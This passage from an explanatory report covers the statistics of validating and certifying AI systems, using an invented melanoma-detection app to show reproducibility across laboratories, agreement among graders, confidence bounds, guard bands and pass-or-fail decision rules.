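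A validated method can still go wrong later. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from Europe's directorate for the quality of medicines, explains that laboratories must monitor the validity of their results and record the data so that they can detect trends. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* recommends control materials, repeated tests and control charts, with limits set beforehand, and comparisons with other laboratories. The app's tester could run a frozen version of the app on the same 300 photographs before every test. If that version no longer flags the same lesions, something in the laboratory's set-up has changed.

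### What the AI testing documents offer

ISO/IEC 17025 is a full international standard, and laboratories have to meet its requirements to be accredited. Four ISO/IEC documents deal with testing or evaluating AI itself, and they carry less weight:

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, is a technical specification with both requirements and guidance. It applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers identify the system's risks and then choose suitable tests of its data, its model and the whole system.
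- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, or DTS 42119-3, is a draft specification that gives guidance on mathematical proof, simulation and statistical evaluation as complements to testing. After a vote on the final draft, ISO/IEC sent it back to the committee in October 2025.
- ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation* (2024), or TS 25058, is a published specification, but it contains guidance on evaluating quality. It sets no thresholds and leaves the details of test methods to other standards. ISO/IEC has marked it for revision.
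- ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), or TR 29119-11, is a technical report, so it offers guidelines only. It describes the "test oracle problem", the difficulty of knowing what the correct output should be. ISO/IEC began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

These documents help a tester decide what kinds of test to run. None is a complete procedure with known performance, so a laboratory that follows them still has to validate its own method.

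### Testing systems whose score is already known

Few reference materials like NIST's reference paint exist for AI, so a tester who wants to check a method's trueness usually has to make one. The simplest is a dummy program that replays prepared answers. If the dummy flags exactly 950 of 1,000 melanomas, the test must report a sensitivity of 95 percent. Any other figure means there is a fault in the counting, the weighting or the treatment of unusable photographs.

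A program that does nothing is the equivalent of a chemist's blank and should score zero. Some published tests fail this check. On a well-known benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

The tester can also introduce a known fault into the real app, for example by changing it so that it never flags a lesion photographed with one of the two approved phones. If 30 percent of the melanoma photographs are supposed to come from that phone, and the app flagged 95 percent of melanomas on each phone before the change, sensitivity should fall to 66.5 percent. If sensitivity stays at 95 percent, the test set probably contains no photographs from that phone.

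The tester can check the scoring script with two techniques from software testing. TR 29119-11 describes back-to-back testing, in which a second version of a program supplies the expected results. Two programmers could write the script separately and compare their scores. TS 25058 recommends metamorphic testing, which checks a known relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, shuffling the photographs should not change the score. If it does, the script may be matching answers to the wrong lesions.

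These checks don't reveal wrong diagnoses in the test labels, because the dummy program takes its answers from those labels. TS 42119-2 notes that the term "ground truth" does not imply that the labels match the real world. Planted faults are also simpler than natural ones, so a test that detects a completely disabled camera might still miss a slight weakness on pale melanomas. The Standards Council of Canada similarly warns chemists that reference materials can show less variation than real samples.

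### Repeating the test

To check repeatability, the tester repeats the test. The melanoma app is deterministic, so the same file always produces the same answer. Repeating the test on the same stored photographs will therefore give the same sensitivity every time, with a standard deviation of zero.

In the clinic, however, the app receives new photographs, and two photographs of the same lesion differ slightly in angle, light and focus. In an invented example, doctors photograph each of 1,000 melanomas several times before removing it. The app flags 900 of the melanomas in all of their photographs and the other 100 in half of theirs. For each test run, the tester randomly picks one photograph of each melanoma.

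The average sensitivity is 95 percent. If the 100 borderline lesions vary independently, the number flagged has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, which is 0.5 percentage points of sensitivity. A tester who used only one stored photograph per lesion would miss this variation.

### Three laboratories, one app

In another invented study, this time of reproducibility, three laboratories each test the same frozen version of the app five times on all the photographs of those 1,000 melanomas, using their own staff, computers and image-conversion software.

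| Laboratory (invented) | Sensitivity in five runs, percent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.2, 93.1, 93.9, 94.3, 93.5 | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 95.5, 94.5, 95.0, 94.5, 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 96.1, 96.9, 95.8, 95.7, 96.5 | 96.2 | 0.5 |

The within-laboratory standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the three means is 1.2. Variances add up, so

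reproducibility standard deviation = √(0.5² + 1.2²) = √1.69 = 1.3 percentage points.

Some of the spread between the means comes from chance in the individual runs. Subtracting that share (0.5² / 5, or 0.05) from the variance of the means gives a between-laboratory standard deviation of 1.18, which still rounds to 1.2. With a reproducibility standard deviation of 1.3, single results from two laboratories would differ by at most about 3.6 points in 95 percent of comparisons.

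If Laboratory A repeated the test a hundred times, it would only become more certain of its own result, 93.8. Three laboratories are also too few to measure the variation between laboratories well. If laboratory means follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1.2 calculated from three of them is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.6 to 7.5.

All three laboratories used the same lesions, so the 1.3 does not include the variation from drawing a different sample of patients. A verdict on the app has to account for both.

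### Finding out which small choices matter

Because the app is deterministic, the cause of the differences is easier to find. If the tester changes one step and reruns the app on the same stored files, any change in the answers must come from that step. Suppose laboratory A compresses its photographs more than laboratory C does. When A switches to C's setting, 15 missed melanomas become correct flags and 3 correct flags become misses. Sensitivity rises by 1.2 points, half the difference between the two laboratories. The tester should report both counts, since 100 changes in each direction would leave the sensitivity the same.

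Other choices to vary include the file format, cropping, colour correction, the graphics processor, and how the scoring script handles a missing answer. For a language model, the wording of the prompt matters too. A balanced plan can examine seven choices, each with two options, in eight runs if no choice changes the effect of another.

Once the tester knows that compression matters, the remedy depends on where the files are compressed. If only the laboratory compresses them, the method should prescribe one compression setting. If the clinics' phones also compress them, the variation is part of the application domain, and removing it would make the test less realistic.

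Small choices can also have large effects in published tests. Caban cites a study of a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated shop customers. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A conformity test needs less of this flexibility because the claim being tested is about the product customers receive. It should use the same prompts and settings that they will use.

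### Graders as measuring instruments

A script can count the melanoma app's yes-or-no answers, but free-text answers need a grader, which can be a person or another language model. The grader usually scores each answer with a rubric, a written scoring guide. Because the grader acts as a measuring instrument, the laboratory needs to check how well its scores agree with experts' scores, whether they are biased and whether they stay consistent over time.

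Cohen's kappa is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The basic version treats every disagreement alike, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of graders and with missing ratings.

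For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = *V*ᵢ / (*V*ᵢ + *V*ᵣ + *V*ₑ),

where *V*ᵢ is the variance between the items graded, *V*ᵣ is the variance caused by some graders being stricter than others, and *V*ₑ is the remaining variance. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version leaves out *V*ᵣ and only measures whether the graders rate the items consistently relative to one another.

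The choice between consistency and absolute agreement matters when a test has a pass mark. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four language-model graders with human experts. For empathy and helpfulness, the consistency coefficients were between 0.73 and 0.91, but the absolute agreement coefficients were only between 0.29 and 0.74. A grader with high consistency but low absolute agreement could rank two models correctly and still put both on the wrong side of the pass mark. For safety and relevance, absolute agreement was no higher than 0.28.

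A single strict or lenient rater can also bias the results. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored language models' behaviour over many days. One rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. The researchers used the median of the four ratings, which limits the influence of one unusual rater. A laboratory with only one rater cannot limit bias this way and may not notice it.

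Automated graders range from simple rules to language models. Caban cites a comparison in which a rule that searched for expected text agreed with two human graders at a kappa of 0.05, hardly better than chance. A single language model reached 0.57, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.84. Combining three language models reached only 0.43, so adding graders does not always help.

Caban also had three language models help classify 55 papers on AI evaluation. The four raters, including Caban, agreed well on which agreement statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether that statistic suited the study (0.54). The models quoted the papers to support their classifications, but 8 to 10 percent of the quotations did not appear in the papers. Language models may therefore be adequate for checking whether an answer contains a stated fact, but they need closer supervision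 when the rubric calls for judgement. According to the classification, 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, so their readers cannot tell how good the grading was.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This validation applies only to the version of the grading model used for it. In an invented example, a laboratory keeps 500 graded answers as a control set. The grading model passed 450 of them before an update and passes 465 after it. The next system tested would score about 3 percentage points higher than under the old version without being any better. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to determine the effect of such changes and to validate the method again if the changes affect the original validation. The laboratory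 should therefore keep the old version until experts have examined the answers on which the two versions disagree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for grading safety and 0.80 for scores used to decide compliance. As an example of grading that falls far short, Caban cites *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated AI-written answers about mental health with ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295.

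Only two of the eight factors are direct ratings of harm. The ICC was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood, so agreement on safety was poor. The lowest and highest values in the range were for other qualities, 0.087 for how clearly the answers explained the AI's limits and 0.295 for "active listening".

Four language models wrote 360 answers to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. After a joint 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists separately rated every answer on five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. Over all factors combined, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.27, so only about 27 percent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the ICC to 0.53.

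Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the answers a 2 for explaining the AI's limits. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. If a scheme required an average of 3 on this factor, the answers would fail with the first psychiatrist (average 2.1) and pass with the second (3.8).

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and understanding the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect coherent professional philosophies, and that averaging the ratings produces a compromise that no psychiatrist holds. They recommend preserving the disagreement instead.

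However, the low coefficients may exaggerate the disagreement. The ICC falls when the items hardly differ, even if the graders' ratings are close. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, alpha was negative for the models on which the raters agreed most, because those models' behaviour barely changed. A similar effect may have lowered the coefficients for the harm ratings, where one psychiatrist's averages were 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. The meaning of those averages is also unclear, because Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret high harm scores as more harm. Neither problem explains the gap between the 4s and the 2s.

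Better agreement is possible with a different rubric. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, narrowed its questions and arranged them in a flow structure. Trained clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations then reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and language-model graders agreed with clinicians at least as well. The two studies used different conversations and statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the result makes it doubtful that psychiatrists' philosophies always prevent agreement on safety.

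The psychiatrists' ratings could not support a pass-or-fail decision, and hiring more psychiatrists to use the same rubric would not fix that. Caban rightly concludes that the property needs a better definition. For example, a scheme could require testers to check whether an answer to a suicidal person mentions emergency help. But whoever writes that requirement has already decided how directive an AI should be, which is one of the things the psychiatrists disagreed about. The scheme should therefore state and justify that choice, as with the threshold for missed melanomas.

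### Agreement without validity

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Caban's example is a scoring rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so running it again or in another laboratory would not reveal the error.

Several language models can make the same mistake, for example because their training data is similar. The language-model graders in *VERA-MH* had an agreement of 0.78, which by itself does not show that they recognise dangerous advice. Caban recommends using graders from at least two providers, which makes shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out. Human experts with the same training can also miss the same problems.

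Evidence of validity has to come from outside the grading. Testers can ask specialists whether the cases cover everything the claim is about, or compare the score with an outcome that matters in real use. For the melanoma app, doctors could follow up with patients whose lesions the app cleared. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and the prevalence assumed for the clinics, the app should miss about 10 melanomas among 10,000 lesions. If doctors later found that it had missed 30, the test would be wrong even if all three laboratories had reported the same score.

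## Calculating uncertainty and deciding pass or fail

Even a valid and reproducible test covers only some of the melanomas in the application domain. The tester has to work out how far a result on a sample supports a claim about the whole domain, and someone has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for a pass.

### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose the app finds a share *p* of all melanomas in the domain, and the tester draws *n* of them at random. The chance that the app finds every one is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at least 95 percent, the tester needs enough melanomas that an app at exactly 95 percent would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The condition is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and taking logarithms gives the general rule

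*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required success rate),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Required success rate | Cases needed, all correct, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The number of failure-free cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate, an approximation that biometric testers call the rule of 3. Reducing the tolerated failure rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many cases. The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours would require about three billion hours without a failure, so nobody can establish such a rate by testing alone.

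"95 percent confidence" means that if testers applied this rule to many apps that fall short of the requirement, at most one in twenty would pass. It does not mean that an app that passed has a 95 percent chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how many of the submitted apps fall short.

A test that allows no failures needs a smaller sample but is more likely to reject a good product. An app that finds 99 percent of melanomas has only a 55 percent chance of finding 59 in a row. The tester can allow one miss in a sample of 93 melanomas, or two in a sample of 124, and protect users equally well.

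### Why 960 out of 1,000 is not enough

When the app misses some cases, the tester can calculate a lower confidence bound. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, looks for the true sensitivity at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of exactly 5 percent. If the app flags *x* of *n* melanomas, the lower bound is the value of *p* that solves

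Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from *k* = *x* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*.

Suppose the app flags 960 of 1,000 melanomas (an invented result). The observed sensitivity is 96 percent, but the lower bound is 94.8 percent. An app with a true sensitivity of exactly 95 percent would flag 960 or more in about 8 percent of such tests, which is too often for a rule that allows 5 percent. The probability falls to 6.0 percent for 961 or more and 4.3 percent for 962 or more, so the app needs at least 962 correct flags to meet the claim of at least 95 percent. The maker derived that claim from the harm that doctors and patients would tolerate.

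The verdict can be wrong in two ways. The user's risk is the chance that an app below 95 percent passes, and the supplier's risk is the chance that an app above 95 percent fails. The table gives the binomial probability of a pass for three test designs.

| True sensitivity | 59 melanomas, no misses | 1,000 melanomas, at most 38 misses | 4,000 melanomas, at most 177 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
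| 95% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 96% | 9% | 41% | 92% |
| 97% | 17% | 94% | over 99% |
| 99% | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |

All three designs protect the user about equally well against an app that only just misses the requirement, but they differ in how often an app that meets it fails. With 1,000 melanomas, the supplier of an app with a true sensitivity of 96 percent faces about a 59 percent risk of failing, even though the app meets the requirement.

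A supplier can plan for this. If *p*₀ is the required rate and *p*₁ the rate the supplier believes the app achieves, the necessary number of cases is approximately

*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *z*₁ is 1.645 for a user's risk of 5 percent and *z*₂ is 1.28 for a supplier's risk of 10 percent. With *p*₁ at 96 percent, this gives about 3,700 melanomas. With *p*₁ at 97 percent, it gives about 830. Since the clinics in the example see about 4,000 melanomas a year, a supplier whose app is only one point better than required would need nearly all of them. Improving the app may be cheaper than proving such a small margin.

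### Decision rules and guard bands

The usual reference for deciding pass or fail from a measurement is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with other measurement bodies and that practitioners cite as JCGM 106. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must meet, from the acceptance limit, which the measured value must meet. The interval between them is the guard band. For the app, the tolerance limit is 95 percent and the acceptance limit is the pass mark of 962 out of 1,000, so the guard band is 1.2 percentage points.

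Under simple acceptance, any measured sensitivity of 95 percent or more passes. If a result falls exactly on the limit, the chance that the verdict is wrong is about 50 percent. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of accreditation bodies, lists common guard bands as multiples of the expanded uncertainty *U*, which is twice the standard uncertainty *u*:

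| Guard band | Probability of falsely accepting an item |
|---|---|
| None (simple acceptance) | up to 50% |
| 0.83 *U* | under 5% |
| *U* | under 2.5% |
| 1.5 *U* | under 0.16% |

These figures assume a single limit and normally distributed measurement errors. The two documents express risk as the probability that the item meets the requirement, given the measured value *y*. For a lower limit *T*, this is Φ((*y* − *T*) / *u*), where *u* is the standard uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In OIML's example, a metal container must withstand at least 490 kilopascals and bursts at a measured 509.7, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6. The measured value is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the limit, so the probability that the container conformed is 99 percent. The calculation assumes that the tester knew little about the container beforehand.

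### A pass mark that includes the laboratory

A pass mark of 962 allows for an unlucky sample of melanomas but not for differences between laboratories. At a sensitivity of 96 percent, the sampling error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points. The invented study in three laboratories gave a reproducibility standard deviation of 1.3 points. The combined standard uncertainty is

*u* = √(0.62² + 1.3²) = 1.44 percentage points,

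and the pass mark for a user's risk of 5 percent is 95 + 1.645 × 1.44, or about 97.4 percent. ILAC's guard band of 0.83 *U* leads to the same figure. An app that flagged 965 of 1,000 melanomas would pass if the tester considered only the sample but fail once the tester included the laboratory.

Combining the two sources of error this way is correct only if they are independent and no variation is counted twice. The figure of 1.3 excludes sampling error but includes a within-laboratory scatter of 0.5 points, which comes partly from which photograph of a borderline melanoma the tester picks. If each melanoma contributes one randomly chosen photograph, the sampling error already includes the variation from that choice. Leaving out the 0.5 then reduces *u* to about 1.35 and the pass mark to 97.2 percent.

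The other weakness, which works against the user, is that the calculation treats the 1.3 as known, although it comes from only three laboratories. In an example from OIML, a laboratory that screens animals for a banned steroid has estimated its standard deviation from ten samples. To allow for the small number, the laboratory multiplies the standard deviation by 1.83 instead of 1.645. A similar correction for the app would use a factor of about 2.1 and raise the pass mark to about 98.1 percent.

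Testing on 4,000 melanomas instead of 1,000 would halve the sampling error but lower the pass mark only from 97.4 to 97.2 percent. Prescribing one compression setting for all laboratories would be more effective, since compression explained half the difference between two of them. Averaging the results of three laboratories on the same melanomas would lower the pass mark to about 96.6 percent.

### Who bears the error

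The choice between simple and guarded acceptance determines who bears the risk from the remaining uncertainty. The table shows how often an app would pass under each rule if the combined standard uncertainty were 1.44 points at every level.

| True sensitivity | Simple acceptance (95.0% or more) | Guarded acceptance (97.4% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 24% | 1% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 96% | 76% | 17% |
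| 97% | 92% | 39% |
| 98% | 98% | 66% |

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", but patients and the supplier face different risks. Under this rule, an app at 94 percent passes about a quarter of tests, and patients bear the consequences. Under guarded acceptance, the supplier bears most of the burden, because even an app at 98 percent fails a third of tests. Since a missed melanoma can kill, guarded acceptance is the better rule for a first certificate, but only together with an effort to reduce the uncertainty. Without that effort, a guard band mostly puts suppliers at a disadvantage because of differences between laboratories.

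An authority that wants to take an app off the market must instead show that it falls short of the requirement. OIML illustrates this approach, called guarded rejection, with speeding. If the limit is 100 kilometres per hour and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, the police should issue a ticket only from a reading of about 107, so that they can be 99.9 percent sure the driver was speeding. To be 95 percent confident that the app's sensitivity was below 95 percent, an authority would have to measure less than about 92.6 percent. Between 92.6 and 97.4 percent, neither the maker nor the authority can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

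ILAC also allows four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A conditional pass means that the measured value meets the limit but lies inside the guard band. This is more informative than a pass, but a certificate that permits sale has to be either issued or refused, so the scheme would have to specify in advance whether a conditional pass is enough for a certificate or leads to further testing.

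The tester must fix the decision rule before the measurement, since the same result can pass under one guard band and fail under another. According to ILAC, the laboratory has to agree the rule with its customer unless the law or the standard already contains one. It also has to document the level of risk. ILAC reasons that the recipient of the statement specifies the rule and therefore takes the risk. That works when a factory has its own gauges calibrated. But the maker of the melanoma app is the laboratory's customer and profits from a lenient rule, while patients take the risk without having agreed to the rule. For AI systems that can harm third parties, the rule should therefore come from the law, a standard or the certification scheme. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the British accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix on the problem with rules that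 ignore measurement uncertainty.

Authorities may care more about the overall risk across all certified apps than about the risk for any one app. Suppose suppliers submit 100 apps, half with a true sensitivity of 94 percent and half with 97 percent. Simple acceptance would pass about 12 of the bad apps and 46 of the good ones, so one certificate in five would be wrong. Guarded acceptance would reduce that to about one in forty. If only 5 of the 100 apps were bad, simple acceptance would produce about one wrong certificate in seventy. ILAC calls this average risk the global risk and warns that it can be as low as 2 percent while the risk for a particular item near the limit is close to 50 percent.

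### Several photographs of one melanoma

The binomial formulas treat every case as independent. Suppose the 1,000 photographs in the test show only 500 melanomas, with two pictures of each. If the app misses a melanoma in one picture, it will probably miss it in the other, so the second picture adds little information. With *m* photographs per melanoma and a correlation ρ between the app's answers to them, the effective number of cases is

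*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives the same formula for repeated answers from one model. If the correlation is 0.8, the 1,000 photographs provide as much information as about 556 independent ones. The sampling error rises from 0.62 to 0.83 points, and a tester who ignored this would set the pass mark too low.

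Several melanomas on one patient have a similar but usually weaker effect. The simplest remedy is to select one photograph per patient at random. A tester who wants to use every photograph has to calculate the uncertainty from the variation between patients, not between photographs.

### Many groups tested at once

The app's maker could also promise a sensitivity of at least 90 percent in each of three groups of skin types. If the app has to pass in every group, the user needs no extra protection, because an app that falls short in one group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing there. However, the supplier's risk grows with the number of groups. If the results are independent, an app with a 90 percent chance of passing in each group has about a 73 percent chance of passing in all three, and only a 35 percent chance if there are ten groups.

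The user is less protected if the supplier can choose which results to present. A supplier who tests 20 groups in which the app only just misses the requirement has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one favourable result by luck. An auditor who searches 20 groups for a failure has the same risk of wrongly finding one. A simple correction keeps the overall risk below 5 percent by dividing the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests may have an error rate of only 0.25 percent. This requires many more cases per group.

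The app cannot pass for the rarest group, patients with skin types V and VI, with one year's cases. The zero-failure rule requires 29 melanomas to establish a sensitivity of 90 percent, and the clinics see only about 20 a year in these patients. Even if the app found all 20, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 86 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the result would support the promised 90 percent with only 88 percent confidence. The maker can wait for more cases or claim less for these patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that confidence levels for the population as a whole may not hold for groups with few cases in the sample.

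### Stopping early and trying again

Stopping a test as soon as the result is good enough saves money but raises the user's risk. Suppose a tester plans to pass the app if it finds 59 melanomas out of 59. The app misses one, so the tester extends the sample to 93, where one miss is acceptable. After a second miss, the tester extends it to 124, where two are acceptable. Each rule on its own has a user's risk of no more than 5 percent, but an app that detects exactly 95 percent of melanomas has a 7.5 percent chance of passing by the second stage and 9.3 percent by the third. If the tester kept extending the sample and checking the bound, such an app would be certain to pass eventually.

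A tester who wants to look at interim results can divide the 5 percent among the planned looks. With two looks at 2.5 percent each, for example, passing at the first look would require detecting 72 melanomas without a miss. Other rules remain valid however often the tester looks, but they can require more cases than early stopping saves. Mouzouni derived one for deciding which answer a language model gives most often. At an error rate of 5 percent, this rule requires at least 53 answers even if they all agree, so it never ended sampling early in a study with at most 20 answers per question.

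Repeating the whole test causes the same problem. An app at exactly 95 percent passes the test on 1,000 melanomas 4.3 percent of the time. If the supplier may try again with a fresh sample after every failure, the chance of at least one pass is 20 percent after five attempts and 36 percent after ten. The supplier could also go to a different laboratory each time, and none would know about the other tests. A scheme therefore has to make suppliers register each test before it starts and report every result. A good app can fail by bad luck, so a second attempt is reasonable, but the tester should judge it under a rule that takes both attempts into account.

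### These questions or all questions like them

The required uncertainty also depends on which population the result is meant to describe. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

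In an earlier example, the app flags 900 melanomas in every photograph and another 100 in half of their photographs. If the tester picks one photograph of each, the standard error for these 1,000 melanomas is 0.5 points, and it shrinks towards zero with more photographs of the same lesions. For the whole domain, the variance of the result is

*V*ₐ / *n* + *V*ᵦ / (*n* × *k*),

where *V*ₐ is the variance between melanomas, *V*ᵦ is the average variance between photographs of the same melanoma, *n* is the number of melanomas and *k* is the number of photographs of each. Here *V*ₐ is 0.0225 and *V*ᵦ is 0.025, so one photograph of each melanoma gives a standard error of 0.69 points. More photographs can only reduce it to 0.47, because another 1,000 melanomas might include more borderline ones. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears. A certificate concerns future patients, so a conformity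 test needs the version with both terms.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three published benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared the usual simple average with other methods, including generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, a mixed model assumes that

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b*,

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *a* is the language model's ability and *b* is how easy the question is. The statistician treats the values of *b* as random draws from a distribution, which makes it possible to draw conclusions about questions that are not in the test.

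The estimated accuracies hardly changed, but the widths of their intervals did. NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, explains that the simple average produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between the fixed questions as uncertainty. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are valid but wider than necessary. Asking each question several times narrowed them, and mixed models narrowed them further. The intervals for generalized accuracy were still wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. For those pairs, a buyer could not conclude that the higher-scoring model would do better on new questions.

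Mixed models can also show where more testing would help. The language models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on spotting invalid logical arguments. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. A tester could therefore gain more by adding new questions to the table task and by repeating existing questions in the logic task.

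The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. Testers can check some of these against the data, but they cannot use a statistical model to establish that the benchmark questions represent the application domain. Generalized accuracy covers a wider population of questions like those in the benchmark, which may be quite different from what users ask.

### An index for whether a system is good enough

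Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a complete procedure for companies that need to decide whether to release an AI system. The company sets a minimum for a metric and draws a sample with the right proportion of each kind of case. It then estimates a 95 percent confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples of the same size from the original results, with replacement, and observing how much the metric varies. Finally, it calculates a capability index, adapted from quality control in factories:

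index = (mean − required minimum) / (mean − lower end of the interval).

An index below 1 is unacceptable, an index of 1 is the bare minimum, and anything above 2 is excellent. The researchers applied the procedure to two systems from industry.

| | Free space on the cargo deck of an oil platform | Credit card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Right for at least 70% of images | Detects at least 98% of frauds |
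| Result | 35 of 42 (83.3%) | 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) |
| Reported 95% interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Reported index | 1.12 | 1.98 |
| Exact binomial 95% interval | 68.6% to 93.0% | 98.87% to 99.28% |
| Index with the exact interval | 0.9 | about 5 |

With the exact binomial figures, which do not come from the study, the cargo deck system's lower limit falls below 70 percent, so its index moves from acceptable to unacceptable. With a one-sided 95 percent bound, like the one for the melanoma app, the lower limit would be 70.9 percent and the system would just pass. The verdict on 42 images therefore depends on a statistical convention that the company has to choose beforehand. For fraud detection, the reported interval is nearly three times as wide as the exact one, about the width expected from 1,100 frauds instead of 9,033, but the system meets its requirement with either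 interval.

Bootstrapping is also unsuitable for small tests with few errors. If a system gets all 59 cases right, every new sample drawn from those results is also perfect, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, although the exact lower bound is 95 percent.

The index adds little information beyond the confidence bound, since it exceeds 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the requirement. It also grows with the size of the test. If the cargo deck system had been right for 140 of 168 images, its accuracy would be the same, but its index would roughly double and count as excellent. A reader could easily mistake this effect of a larger test for a better AI system. The traditional index used in factories describes how much individual products vary, which does not change when an inspector measures more of them.

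Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, two of whom had worked on the systems in the study. All four intended to use the procedure, though one asked what the index adds when a system is clearly good or bad. The most useful part of the procedure is probably the requirement to agree on a minimum before calculating anything. The sample matters more than the choice of interval. Domain experts considered the 42 images representative. The errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck, so a foggier month could move the error rate outside all of the intervals.

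### A reliability certificate based on repeated answers

Mouzouni proposes a certificate for language models that testers can use only through a supplier's interface. The tester asks each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. For a set of questions with known answers, the tester counts the questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable and divides that count by the total number of questions plus one. This "reliability level" ranged from 66.5 percent for a small model on a general knowledge test to 96.8 percent for a larger model on a truthfulness test.

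This level is an estimate, and in Mouzouni's calculations it was higher than the true value 40 to 47 percent of the time. A pass-or-fail decision should therefore use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which was 1.5 to 8.5 points lower. The certificate also covers only the most frequent of ten answers, while a user normally sees a single answer. In the truthfulness test, a language model decided which answers were correct, and the top score went to that model's own answers.

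The method can also return a set of candidate answers for each question, with a warning when the right answer may not be among them. In at least 90 percent of cases, the set should contain an acceptable answer or carry the warning. For the strongest model, however, the warning appeared on 72 to 90 percent of the questions in three of the five benchmarks, including many questions that the model answered correctly every time. A doctor or clerk would soon learn to ignore it. The 90 percent guarantee also requires that the test questions and future questions be interchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same population. It no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions or the supplier updates the model.

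## Testing general-purpose models and agents

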